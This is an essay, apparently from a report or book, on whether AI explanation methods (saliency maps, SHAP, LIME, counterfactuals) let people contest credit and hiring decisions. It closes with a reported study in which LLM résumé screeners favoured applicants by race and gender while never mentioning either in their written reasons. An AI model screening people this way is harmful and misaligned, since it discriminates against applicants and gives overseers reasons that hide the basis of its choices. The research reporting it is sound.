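Attribution methods for images produce a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered to a model's output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of a trained image-recognition network with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they compared the new map with the original. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal.

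The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a tool that traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed. In a picture of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible through several rounds of randomising, but the information about which pixels counted for or against the answer disappeared almost immediately.

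In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of the training examples but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the picture.

If an attribution method gives the same explanation for a trained model and for one that has learned nothing, its output is not evidence of why a model refused anyone, however convincing it looks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the methods that failed this test had scored well on other measures, so good scores on those measures don't make up for failing it. Passing the test shows only that the explanation responds to the model in some way.

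Later work partly overturned the verdict on Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, so it was clear what a trained network should use. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed clearly from those for a random network. A failure therefore counts against a method only on the kind of task tested. Researchers still use the original check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

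A lender's data are tabular, so its attribution tool would need its own test. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compares SHAP values from a classifier that was 96 percent accurate on medical data with those from the same classifier trained on random labels. The two sets were hard to tell apart. The paper illustrates this with individual cases and does not measure how often it happens. Still, an applicant's expert could reasonably ask a lender to run the same comparison on its credit model.

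### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal that one method attributed partly to a bankruptcy, while another showed the bankruptcy counting in the applicant's favour.

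The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features, and the models had to predict their COMPAS risk group. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. They also tended to disagree at least as much for a neural network as for a simpler model.

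Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the invented example, −0.5 and zero are correct answers to different questions. A court should worry more about how people choose between the answers. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Some preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, some because its explanation matched their intuition, and some because they thought it suited data in tables. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two suggested measuring how well the explanation matched the model.

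An explanation chosen because it fits someone's intuition will seem plausible to them whether or not it is faithful to what the model used. A refused applicant should therefore want to know when the lender chose its attribution method, and whether it had already seen results from other methods.

More recent studies of credit data still find that attribution tools disagree, though more about the order of features than about which ones matter. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME and SHAP shared six of their ten most important features on German Credit. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which used a different credit-risk model, they shared eight of ten, but LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. These rankings cover the whole model, but a letter giving four reasons for one decision could still differ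 a lot depending on the tool.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The zero in the invented example is an instance of a general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that many attribution methods can do no better than guessing at some questions about a model. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the gap between this person's output and the baseline average. It is also *linear*, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both.
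- The feature can take many values, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
- The model could have any of a rich variety of shapes. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not.

Suppose someone wants to use an attribution to decide whether a little more income would raise an applicant's score or lower it. She may adopt any rule she likes, such as "a negative value means that more income would help". Take the rate at which the rule is guaranteed to be right when the first answer is true, and the rate at which it is guaranteed to be right when the second is true. The theorem says that

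$$\text{first rate} + \text{second rate} \leq 1$$

A coin toss already achieves 1, with a rate of one half for each.

The proof keeps the model the same near the applicant and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value. In the table above, for example, if the score at 0 percent were 40 instead of 50, the attribution for credit use would rise from 0 to 10, though the score of anyone who uses about 60 percent would stay the same.

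The theorem concerns guarantees across all possible models, and attribution methods may work better on the models that lenders train. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approvals, with ten neural networks for each. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

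*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar result inside a language model. It compared SHAP scores for 116 features of the model's internal activity with the effects of changing those features. The scores had a moderate correlation, of about 0.26 to 0.28, with the size of each feature's effect. They did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down, which a refused applicant would want to know first.

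A lender's expert testifying that low income had a SHAP value of −12 does not prove that a higher income would have helped. The lender can check this by running the model again with a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this approach needs when the output cannot change faster than the inputs. About 20,000 runs are enough to catch, without false alarms, over 90 percent of cases where changing ten features by up to 5 percent can shift the output by more than 1 percent. For a single feature, their formula requires five runs.

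Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked whether the recipient of an explanation can learn anything from it about how the model would treat other cases. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the decision alone leaves possible. They proved that SHAP values, even exact ones, are uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can single out tiny groups of people for different predictions without affecting the recipient's SHAP values. The values become informative if the recipient knows that the tree's depth is limited.

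This 2025 work, revised in November 2026, gives more reason for hope than the earlier theorem. It shows that an applicant who suspects that the model treats similar people differently would learn more from her attributions if the lender also disclosed a limit on the model's complexity. But an explanation counts as informative in this work even if it rules out very little.

A third theorem concerns features that overlap, such as income and rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (roughly, putting all the features in order) at once. Equally good models can rely on overlapping features to different degrees, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the next. A lender can still give a faithful ranking for the one model it used. But if retraining that model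 on the same data would swap the first two reasons in the letter, an applicant could fairly object that the reasons depend as much on the lender's choice of model as on her.

### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

A developer who is looking for bugs wants the most revealing explanation available. A lender explaining a refusal to someone who may sue it does not. Bordt and colleagues built their case against attributions on this difference, and it runs as follows:

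1. The law expects explanations to help people contest decisions, which works only if the explanations are true.
2. A complex model has no single true reason for an output. Every method has to decide which property of the model to describe.
3. The lender makes that decision. It also chooses the method's settings, the people with whom it compares the applicant, and the model itself.
4. It therefore has many defensible explanations to pick from, and a reason to pick the one that is hardest to challenge.
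5. An outsider cannot object that the explanation is incorrect, because no correct one exists to compare it with.

Their experiments mostly support the third and fourth steps. Four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and the same model. Each applicant in the German Credit dataset had more than 100 counterfactual explanations, and fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another. In a constructed example with two groups, comparing a person with her own group instead of with everyone moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to the other. These differences can arise without deceit, but an operator can also deliberately make attributions look innocent.

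The argument's second step is open to challenge. Many narrow questions about a complex model's output have a single answer, even though the output has no single reason. For example, whether an applicant would have got the loan without the late payment on her file doesn't depend on the choice of method. The argument works best against laws that require lenders to give "the reasons" and let them decide what that means. It works less well where the law or a court specifies the question, though a lender could still choose its model with the answers in mind.

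The legal half of the paper is now out of date. Bordt and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation and that the Court of Justice would have to settle the matter. The Court did so in February 2025 for solely automated decisions. The draft AI Act they discussed did not yet include Article 86.

Research that connects explanation methods with legal duties has had trouble keeping up with changes in the law. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts think the GDPR requires of explanations, left out the AI Act because the draft had no individual right to an explanation when the researchers designed the study. It also appeared a month before the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment. For *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), a legal expert sorted the Act's duties by criteria including who receives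 the explanation and what it has to explain, and the study ranked methods by how well their properties match those duties. A lender could use such a ranking to rule out unsuitable tools, but not to show a court that a particular attribution is faithful, because the experiments above suggest that faithfulness depends on the model and the question.

### Exact values, fixed rules and known models

Calculating SHAP exactly, which is possible for models built from decision trees, only partly answers these criticisms. It removes sampling error, which can make an explanation change from one day to the next, but it does not remove the other choices involved. Exact SHAP for trees was one of the four conflicting methods in the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, and the theorems all assume exact values.

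A regulator could do more by prescribing the method and the comparison group for every lender. This would take away much of a lender's freedom, though not its choice of model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a checklist of what to report. The regulator would also have to specify how to test whether an explanation is faithful, because the tests conflict. One common test removes the features named in the explanation and measures how much the output changes, while another keeps only those features and checks whether the output stays the same.

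The two tests give conflicting results for the applicant mentioned earlier, who has two problems, either of which triggers the same penalty. An explanation that names only one problem fails the first test, because the penalty remains when that problem is removed, but passes the second, because that problem alone triggers the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues examine such conflicts between measures of faithfulness.

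*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that is more useful to a court. It calls an attribution faithful if it predicts, within a stated margin, what happens when someone makes a stated kind of change. Training must also have included that kind of change, so that the test does not depend on the model's output on impossible records. If a lender claimed this kind of faithfulness, the other side's expert could check the claim.

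Researchers can also test a method on a model whose workings they already know. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with hand-built models, because a model trained on artificial data may not learn the pattern that researchers put there. A court has little reason to trust a method that fails on a simple hand-built model, but success there does not guarantee success on a lender's much larger model.

### What a neutral auditor would need

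An auditor has no reason to prefer a convenient explanation, but needs the right access to check one. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only people's data, the decisions about them and the explanations they received. A consumer group that pooled its members' refusal letters would be in this position. To check an explanation meant to hold for people similar to one applicant, the group would have to find enough such people.

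The number of cases the group needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people each explanation covers. If an explanation holds for one applicant in a million, the group needs something like a million cases or more. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example with 20 features in which any reasonably accurate linear explanation would cover fewer than one case in a billion. Their results apply to LIME and similar methods but not to SHAP, whose values don't refer to a definite set of similar people.

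The expert in CK's case in Vienna proposed checking the credit bureau's account against a sample of at least 25 people. That can work for a scorecard, because the same formula applies to everyone, but one person's local explanation is almost no help in checking another's. A court or data protection authority has to be able to run the model to verify local explanations. The procedure that the Court of Justice created for trade secrets could give it that access.

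Bordt and colleagues think that an auditor who can run the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. That is sound advice about the lender's explanations, but an auditor who calculates her own may save time by using them to decide which inputs to change first. *XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that explanations considerably reduced the average number of runs an audit needed, at least when the explanations were correct. In the invented example, she would use the gradient to choose the applicant's credit use, and a single run with it set to 50 percent would show that the lender would have approved the loan.

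## What evidence shows that a particular refusal was wrong

The auditor's test run did not show that the lender was wrong to refuse the applicant, because people who use less of their credit may well be safer borrowers. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanation tools cannot supply evidence that a particular refusal was wrong, but that three other sources can.

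### Three standards for one decision

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but cannot observe this in advance. It estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from features such as income and debt, and approves her if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Writing 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions about a person *i*:

$$
\begin{aligned}
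d^*(i) &= y_i\\
d(x_i) &= 1 \text{ if } p(x_i) > \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0\\
\hat d(\tilde x_i) &= 1 \text{ if } \hat p(\tilde x_i) > \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the decision that fits the facts, which they call normatively correct. Its value *y* is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. The middle line is the decision that is correct given her features and the risk the lender accepts, which they call epistemically correct. Here *x* is her true features, *p* is the real probability that someone with those features repays, and *τ* is the threshold. The bottom line is the decision the lender makes using the features on file, which may contain errors, and the model's estimate of the probability, which may be wrong.

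Suppose the lender requires an 80 percent chance of repayment, and 75 of every 100 people with the applicant's features repay. Refusing all 100 is correct given their features, even though 75 of them would have repaid. Under that requirement, the lender cannot avoid refusing those 75 unless it learns more about each person. But if an applicant's true features give her a 90 percent chance, the lender will refuse her only if her record or the model's estimate is wrong, and it can avoid that kind of mistake.

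This account judges a refusal by the lender's own standards. It deliberately leaves out complaints that 80 percent is too strict or that the model discriminates. Freiesleben and colleagues reason that most disputes never reach a court, and that a lender committed to its own policy should correct a decision that violates it. The applicant can then argue from a policy the lender already accepts. But a lender may prefer not to look for its mistakes, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict.

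The definitions also distinguish precisely between seeking recourse and contesting a refusal. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid and wants advice that will change both that fact and the decision, whereas one who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid.

### Four levels of proof

Freiesleben and colleagues rank what an applicant could show. Only the top two levels give the lender sufficient grounds to reverse the refusal.

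| Level | What she can show | Evidence they think can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Relevant facts that the lender did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features justify an approval | An error in her record, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender decides wrongly about some possible applicant with similar features | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
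| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some possible applicant with similar features | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound intuition |

The intuitions come from an idea of Selbst and Barocas, who argued in 2018 that people can challenge a model when an explanation of it offends common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues pair three common intuitions with three tools:

- Nearly identical people should get the same decision. A counterfactual conflicts with this if a tiny change would have turned the refusal into an approval.
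- More income, other things being equal, should not make an applicant look riskier. LIME can reveal that nearby it does.
- Certain facts are enough to justify an approval. Anchors, a tool that finds a set of conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes nearby, may show that the lender refuses people who meet them.

They then assume that the intuition is correct, and prove that the conflict still establishes only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant. Their toy model shows why. It has one feature, which equals the true chance of repaying, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance exceeds 50 percent. When the true chance is below 50 percent, the estimate is double the true chance. As the true chance rises above 50 percent, the estimate falls steadily from 100 percent to zero. The lender therefore approves people whose true chance is between 25 and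 75 percent. Ada and Ben are two applicants it refuses.

| | True chance | Estimate | Lender's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ada's counterfactual | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| Ben | 76% | 48% | Refuse | Approve |
| Ben's counterfactual | 74% | 52% | Approve | Approve |

Ada and Ben can each show that the lender would approve an almost identical applicant, and both are right that this applicant should get the same decision as they do. But the lender should refuse both Ada and the applicant who resembles her, whereas it should have approved Ben. Neither can tell from the closeness of the counterfactual whether their own refusal was wrong.

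LIME gives even less evidence. For someone whose true chance is 60 percent, the model estimates 80 percent, and its estimate falls as the true chance rises. LIME would accurately report this backwards relationship, even though every decision about people within 10 points of this person is correct.

### How far the argument holds

A close counterfactual, meaning that a small change to the application would have led to approval, is not by itself a sign of error. Treating it as one is generous to applicants, since even a perfect lender needs a cut-off and would approve someone with a 50.1 percent chance of repaying but refuse someone with a 49.9 percent chance. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two applicants aged 17 and 18, of whom only the older can legally take out the loan.

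But Ben can make a stronger case than the argument implies by combining two intuitions. His counterfactual is slightly worse than he is, so the lender must approve Ben too unless it admits that approving that person would have been a mistake. Ada can't argue this way, because her counterfactual is slightly better than she is.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar case in a real dataset, the German Credit data. They searched the refused applicants for the one with the closest counterfactual, and found someone who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have been approved for 1,382. A lender would struggle to explain why it trusts this person with the larger sum but not the smaller one. Because the search was for the most striking case, it doesn't show how common such cases are. The model was also poor, since it correctly classified 68 percent of the applicants held back for testing, while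 approving everyone would have been correct about 70 percent of the time.

The argument about Anchors also has a gap. If certain facts really are enough to justify an approval, and they are true of the applicant, then refusing her was wrong. She has reached the second level, not the third, and did not need the Anchor to get there. The example meant to rule this out uses a person who does not meet the conditions. In practice, it is hard to find a rule without exceptions. For example, a high salary is not enough for someone with large debts, as the lender will point out.

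Most models make some errors, so showing that a model erred on people similar to an applicant does not prove that her refusal was wrong or oblige the lender to reverse it. It may still be a good reason for someone to look at her file.

### An error in the record

The simplest of the three kinds of evidence is an error in the applicant's feature values. A court judgment on her file may belong to someone with the same name, or the file may list a job she has since left. If she proves the true values, and the model approves her when the lender enters them, the refusal was wrong given her true features.

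This proof assumes that the model decides correctly when it has the right data. The lender can hardly dispute that without rejecting the model it used to refuse the applicant. But if she relies on this proof, she cannot comfortably argue in the same letter that the model is unreliable.

To find such errors, she needs to see the data on file and learn what the model does with the corrected values. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let her submit a limited number of altered inputs. This access would have prevented the employee's mistake about the false late payment.

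They find support for this in Recital 71 of the GDPR, which calls on controllers to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors, and in a broad reading of the right to an explanation. Articles 15 and 16 go further than the recital by giving the applicant binding rights to see her data and have them corrected. A right to what-if access is more doubtful. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that a controller might tell someone how a variation in her data would have changed the result, but this is less than letting her run the model herself.

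### Facts that the lender did not consider

A decision can also be correct given the features on file but change once someone considers another fact. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence. In their example, a student accused of cheating produces handwritten notes and the version history of her essay. A loan applicant might produce a signed contract for a permanent job that starts next month.

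Their justification is the principle of total evidence, a rule from philosophy that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They add a theorem that optimal decisions with more features lead to no more mistakes, on average, than optimal decisions with fewer. As stated, the theorem holds only if the threshold for approval is 50 percent. Suppose a lender's threshold is an 80 percent chance of repayment, and 200 applicants look the same on file, 170 of whom would repay. The lender approves them all and makes 30 mistakes. It then learns something that splits them into two groups of 100, with 95 who would repay in the first and 75 in the second. It now refuses the second group and makes 80 mistakes, 5 bad loans and 75 wrong refusals.

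The principle behind the theorem still holds, because a lender with an 80 percent threshold in effect counts one bad loan as equal to four wrong refusals. When its mistakes are weighted this way, their total falls from 120 to 95. More evidence improves the lender's decisions by its own standard, but it does not necessarily help applicants.

In practice, the lender also does not get *all* the evidence, because an applicant will send the job contract and leave out the letter about her unpaid rent. The lender usually has no model that can process a contract, so she has to persuade a person that the new fact changes her chances enough. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the applicant and lender to negotiate, and think the lender should be most willing to listen when its model predicts poorly or is uncertain about her.

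The matching right is her right under Article 22(3) to express her point of view. It is the best fit of the three because the text is binding and "point of view" easily covers new facts. The controller must hear her but doesn't have to agree.

Overruling evidence comes closest to the top level of proof, but even a signed contract only makes it more likely that the applicant would repay. No one can observe at the time of the refusal whether she would.

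### When equally good models disagree

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity. Training a model involves choices that nobody can justify in detail, such as the random numbers used to start the process. Different choices would have given the lender another model that fits the data as well but may disagree about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues count only models that the lender's own selection process could have produced, so all of them reflect the same background knowledge and perform about equally well.

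Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, of which 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. If her features justify a refusal, 30 models are wrong, and if they justify an approval, 70 are. Provided that her data are accurate, the chance that a randomly chosen model decides wrongly about her is therefore at least 30 percent:

$$
\Pr(\text{wrong decision}) \geq \min(\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})
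$$

Testing too few models makes the problem look smaller. With only two models, the share that reaches the less common decision is either 0 or 50 percent. If the true share is 30 percent, the two models would disagree 42 percent of the time, so the estimate would average 21 percent.

The lender should give way because, by assumption, it has no reason to prefer its own model to one that rates her as safe. It refused her because its model rates her as too risky. If the other model has an equal claim to be right, and the lender picked between them by chance, then that choice decided her case. Black, Raghavan and Barocas made a similar argument in 2022, also treating such disagreement as grounds for contesting a decision.

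The objection is that disagreement between models does not show which of them are wrong. The 30 percent measures how much the decision depended on the choice of model, not the probability that this refusal was a mistake. If the 70 models that would have refused the applicant are right, so was the lender. Approving everyone on whom good models disagree would also change the lender's policy. If 78 percent of those people repay, the lender would be accepting a group that falls below its own 80 percent threshold, which is the standard it was supposed to be held to. Equally good models would also have refused some of the people the lender approved, so the argument casts the same doubt on those approvals, even though none of those people will complain.

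The strength of an applicant's claim depends on how widely the estimates vary. One applicant's 100 estimates might all lie between 78 and 81 percent. She is then a borderline case under every model, and the lender can fairly reply that it has to draw the line somewhere. Another's might range from 35 to 95 percent, which means that the lender does not know how risky she is. She has a far better claim. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish these situations, but both applicants could receive the same figure of 30 percent, so a lender should report the range of estimates too.

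Agreement between models is weak evidence that the lender was right to refuse, because a hundred models trained on the same faulty data can all be wrong about the same person. A lender could also produce agreement by using nearly identical models. This is presumably why Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to draw the models at random from all plausible ones, without first looking at the applicant's features.

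Disagreement among models seems a good reason to reconsider a refusal, but rarely enough to reverse it. The lender could send cases on which the models disagree to a loan officer, who might ask for facts the models lack. It could also average the models' estimates for every applicant from the start, so that no one's loan depends on which model the lender happened to use.

The legal basis is the weakest of the three. Freiesleben and colleagues derive a right to learn about the disagreement from the right to an explanation and from Recital 71's call for appropriate statistical procedures. But the EU's Court of Justice described the right to an explanation as covering the procedure "actually applied", and the lender did not apply the other 99 models. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training extra models, opening them to queries and answering every submission would be costly. They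 reply that if a lender cannot give people what they need to contest a decision, perhaps it should not automate it.

### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave a much more hopeful account of explanations in 2017. Two of the three had just argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. They now proposed one that controllers could provide without opening the black box. A program looks for the features closest to the applicant's own that would have received the other decision:

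$$
\min_{x_c} \lVert x - x_c \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat d(x_c) \neq \hat d(x)
$$

Here *x* is her record, *x*<sub>c</sub> is the counterfactual, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. In practice, many programs return a close counterfactual, not necessarily the closest. The method takes little computation and produces a sentence that almost anyone can understand.

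The change that the letter reports depends on how the program measures distance. Suppose an applicant would have qualified with €3,000 more income, €2,000 less debt or one more year at her address. To compare these, the program might divide each change by how much applicants typically differ in that feature, say €15,000, €4,000 and 8 years. The distances are then 0.2, 0.5 and 0.125, so the letter reports the shortest, which is the extra year at her address. With a different scale, the same model could produce a letter about her income or debt instead.

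Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions as well as plan for the next application. Huang and Grote (2026) test that expectation against several kinds of mistake in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They use a less demanding standard than Freiesleben, Meding and König. They hold that information supports a challenge if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers, because a conflict that proves only an error somewhere nearby can still justify a review.

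Counterfactuals are most useful as evidence when the law or the organisation's rules forbid the use of a feature. If a rejected job applicant learns that the employer would have interviewed him had he been white, he can challenge the decision without showing anything about the model's accuracy. He can do so even if one more year of experience would also have got him the interview. Huang and Grote insist that he may rely on any true counterfactual, not only the closest one.

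This is also where recourse and contesting differ most in practice. A counterfactual that gives advice about the future has to mention something the person can change, such as experience, so it can seldom also support a charge of discrimination, which usually concerns something fixed, such as race or age. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to send has a strong incentive to send the advice. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection "explanation hacking".

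Checking whether forbidden features caused a refusal requires changing them in combination as well as one at a time. An employer might reject a woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. Three such features, each with one alternative, give 7 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. Even testing every combination will not reveal that a model uses postcode as a substitute for race if the model never receives race, because changing the entry for race will not change the result.

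Other counterfactuals help only people who have further information. Kyle Behm, an American jobseeker with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs and was rejected after personality tests. To show that the rejection was wrong, he needed to know more than that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to connect the result with his disorder and show from earlier job reports that the disorder did not affect his work.

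A decision can be right even when the model's reason for it is bad. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient named Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have predicted this if he weren't a vegan. Vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. Huang and Grote conclude that the pattern does not fit him. That is a fair objection to the model's reasoning, but the prediction could still be right, because thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

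Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals inefficient for exposing plain errors in the data. A bank refuses Aisha, another hypothetical applicant, a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio as higher than it is. If the bank happens to write that it would have approved her with a ratio below a certain figure, she can calculate that hers is already below it. She can then prove that the bank would approve her true record, which is stronger evidence than a conflict with an intuition and enough to overturn the refusal even by the stricter standard. But this depends on the bank choosing the right counterfactual, and it could have shown her the record it used instead.

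### Letting the applicant ask the questions

Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to choose the counterfactuals. A person would submit several altered versions of her record and see the model's output for each. She, rather than the organisation, would select the changes to test, and she could use what only she knows about her own life. This resembles the what-if access described above and Stewart's proposal for testing from outside.

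The number of queries has to be limited, because someone with unlimited queries may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information from its answers. But a person with five queries could not test all seven combinations above. She also may not know what to ask, just as a patient with a headache may not know which of her habits could be causing it. Huang and Grote suggest helping her with a short document about the model that includes the features it relies on most, and with a case worker who knows the law, the subject and earlier challenges.

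The case worker is the expensive part and probably the most valuable. In Arkansas, a lawyer who knew what to ask the algorithm's inventor raised the decisive question about Ethel Jacobs's care. An organisation could save some money by first showing everyone the data it used, and keeping queries and case workers for the disputes that remain. People might also game the system, and business secrets might be exposed. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this is tolerable, but they warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap remedy that works without such support.

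### Whether explanations lead people to appeal

Both papers discuss in theory what people could do with an explanation. Experiments have mostly measured how an explanation makes people feel about a decision and whether they would contest it.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. According to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, the average intention to appeal on a seven-point scale was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. Participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22.

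The change seems to have come more from courtesy than from scrutiny, since feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. The pattern extends beyond AI. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling, though the effect on trust weakened among those who blamed outside causes for the outcome. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges narrowed when there was a hearing and the decisions were easier to interpret.

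Some people with a lower intention to appeal may have seen that they had no case, while others may have given up a good one, as Metikoš feared after the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment. The Dublin averages cannot show how many people were in each group.

An experiment could test whether an explanation mainly discourages hopeless appeals by giving half the participants a mistaken ruling. Suppose that 60 percent of people in both groups appeal without an explanation, and that the overall rate falls to 40 percent with one. If 55 percent of those with a mistaken ruling still appeal and only 25 percent of the others do, the explanation has mostly discouraged hopeless appeals. If the rate is 40 percent in both groups, the explanation has merely calmed people down, including many with mistaken rulings.

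Imagined cases also leave out the money, time and worry that a real appeal involves. Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers have evaluated AI in the British justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process.

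## A language model that screens job applicants

A rejected job applicant has strong evidence of discrimination if he can show that the employer would have interviewed him under a different name. An employer that screens applications with a large language model can test this by changing the name and running the model again. It can also read the reasons the model writes, or look for the applicant's race or gender in the model's internal activity. These methods can give conflicting answers. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found models that favoured applicants by race and gender but never mentioned either in their written reasons. Such conflicts will matter in the EU, where, from December 2027, Article 86 of the AI Act will in effect require employers to explain these rejections.

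### Realistic details bring out a gap

Karvonen and Marks took about 120 résumés of IT workers and varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. They asked eight models whether to interview each applicant: GPT-4o, two versions of Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four models whose internals anyone can inspect. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of which also forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

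With a bare prompt, the models treated the versions almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from Meta's careers page. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model chose to interview applicants with Black names than applicants with White names, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model favoured White names.

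| Model | Bare prompt | With Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The models also tended to favour women, though usually by a smaller margin. The gaps varied with the instructions in the prompt. When the prompt included a reminder that discrimination is illegal, Mistral selected 98 of 222 versions with Black names and 66 of 222 with White names.

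The praise for diversity on Meta's page does not seem to explain the direction of the gap. When Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, the gap stayed about as large in the three commercial models, and details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. Even with names removed from the résumés, Mistral favoured members of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over members of one at Georgetown or Emory by an average of 7.6 points.

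Asking the commercial models to write brief reasoning before they answered reduced the racial gap. Karvonen and Marks describe the gap as gone, but their figures for GPT-4o still show one of almost 4 points. Telling the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought clear gaps back. An employer that tests a bare prompt could therefore conclude that its system is fair and then create a gap by adding a paragraph about company values.

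### Newer models and other questions

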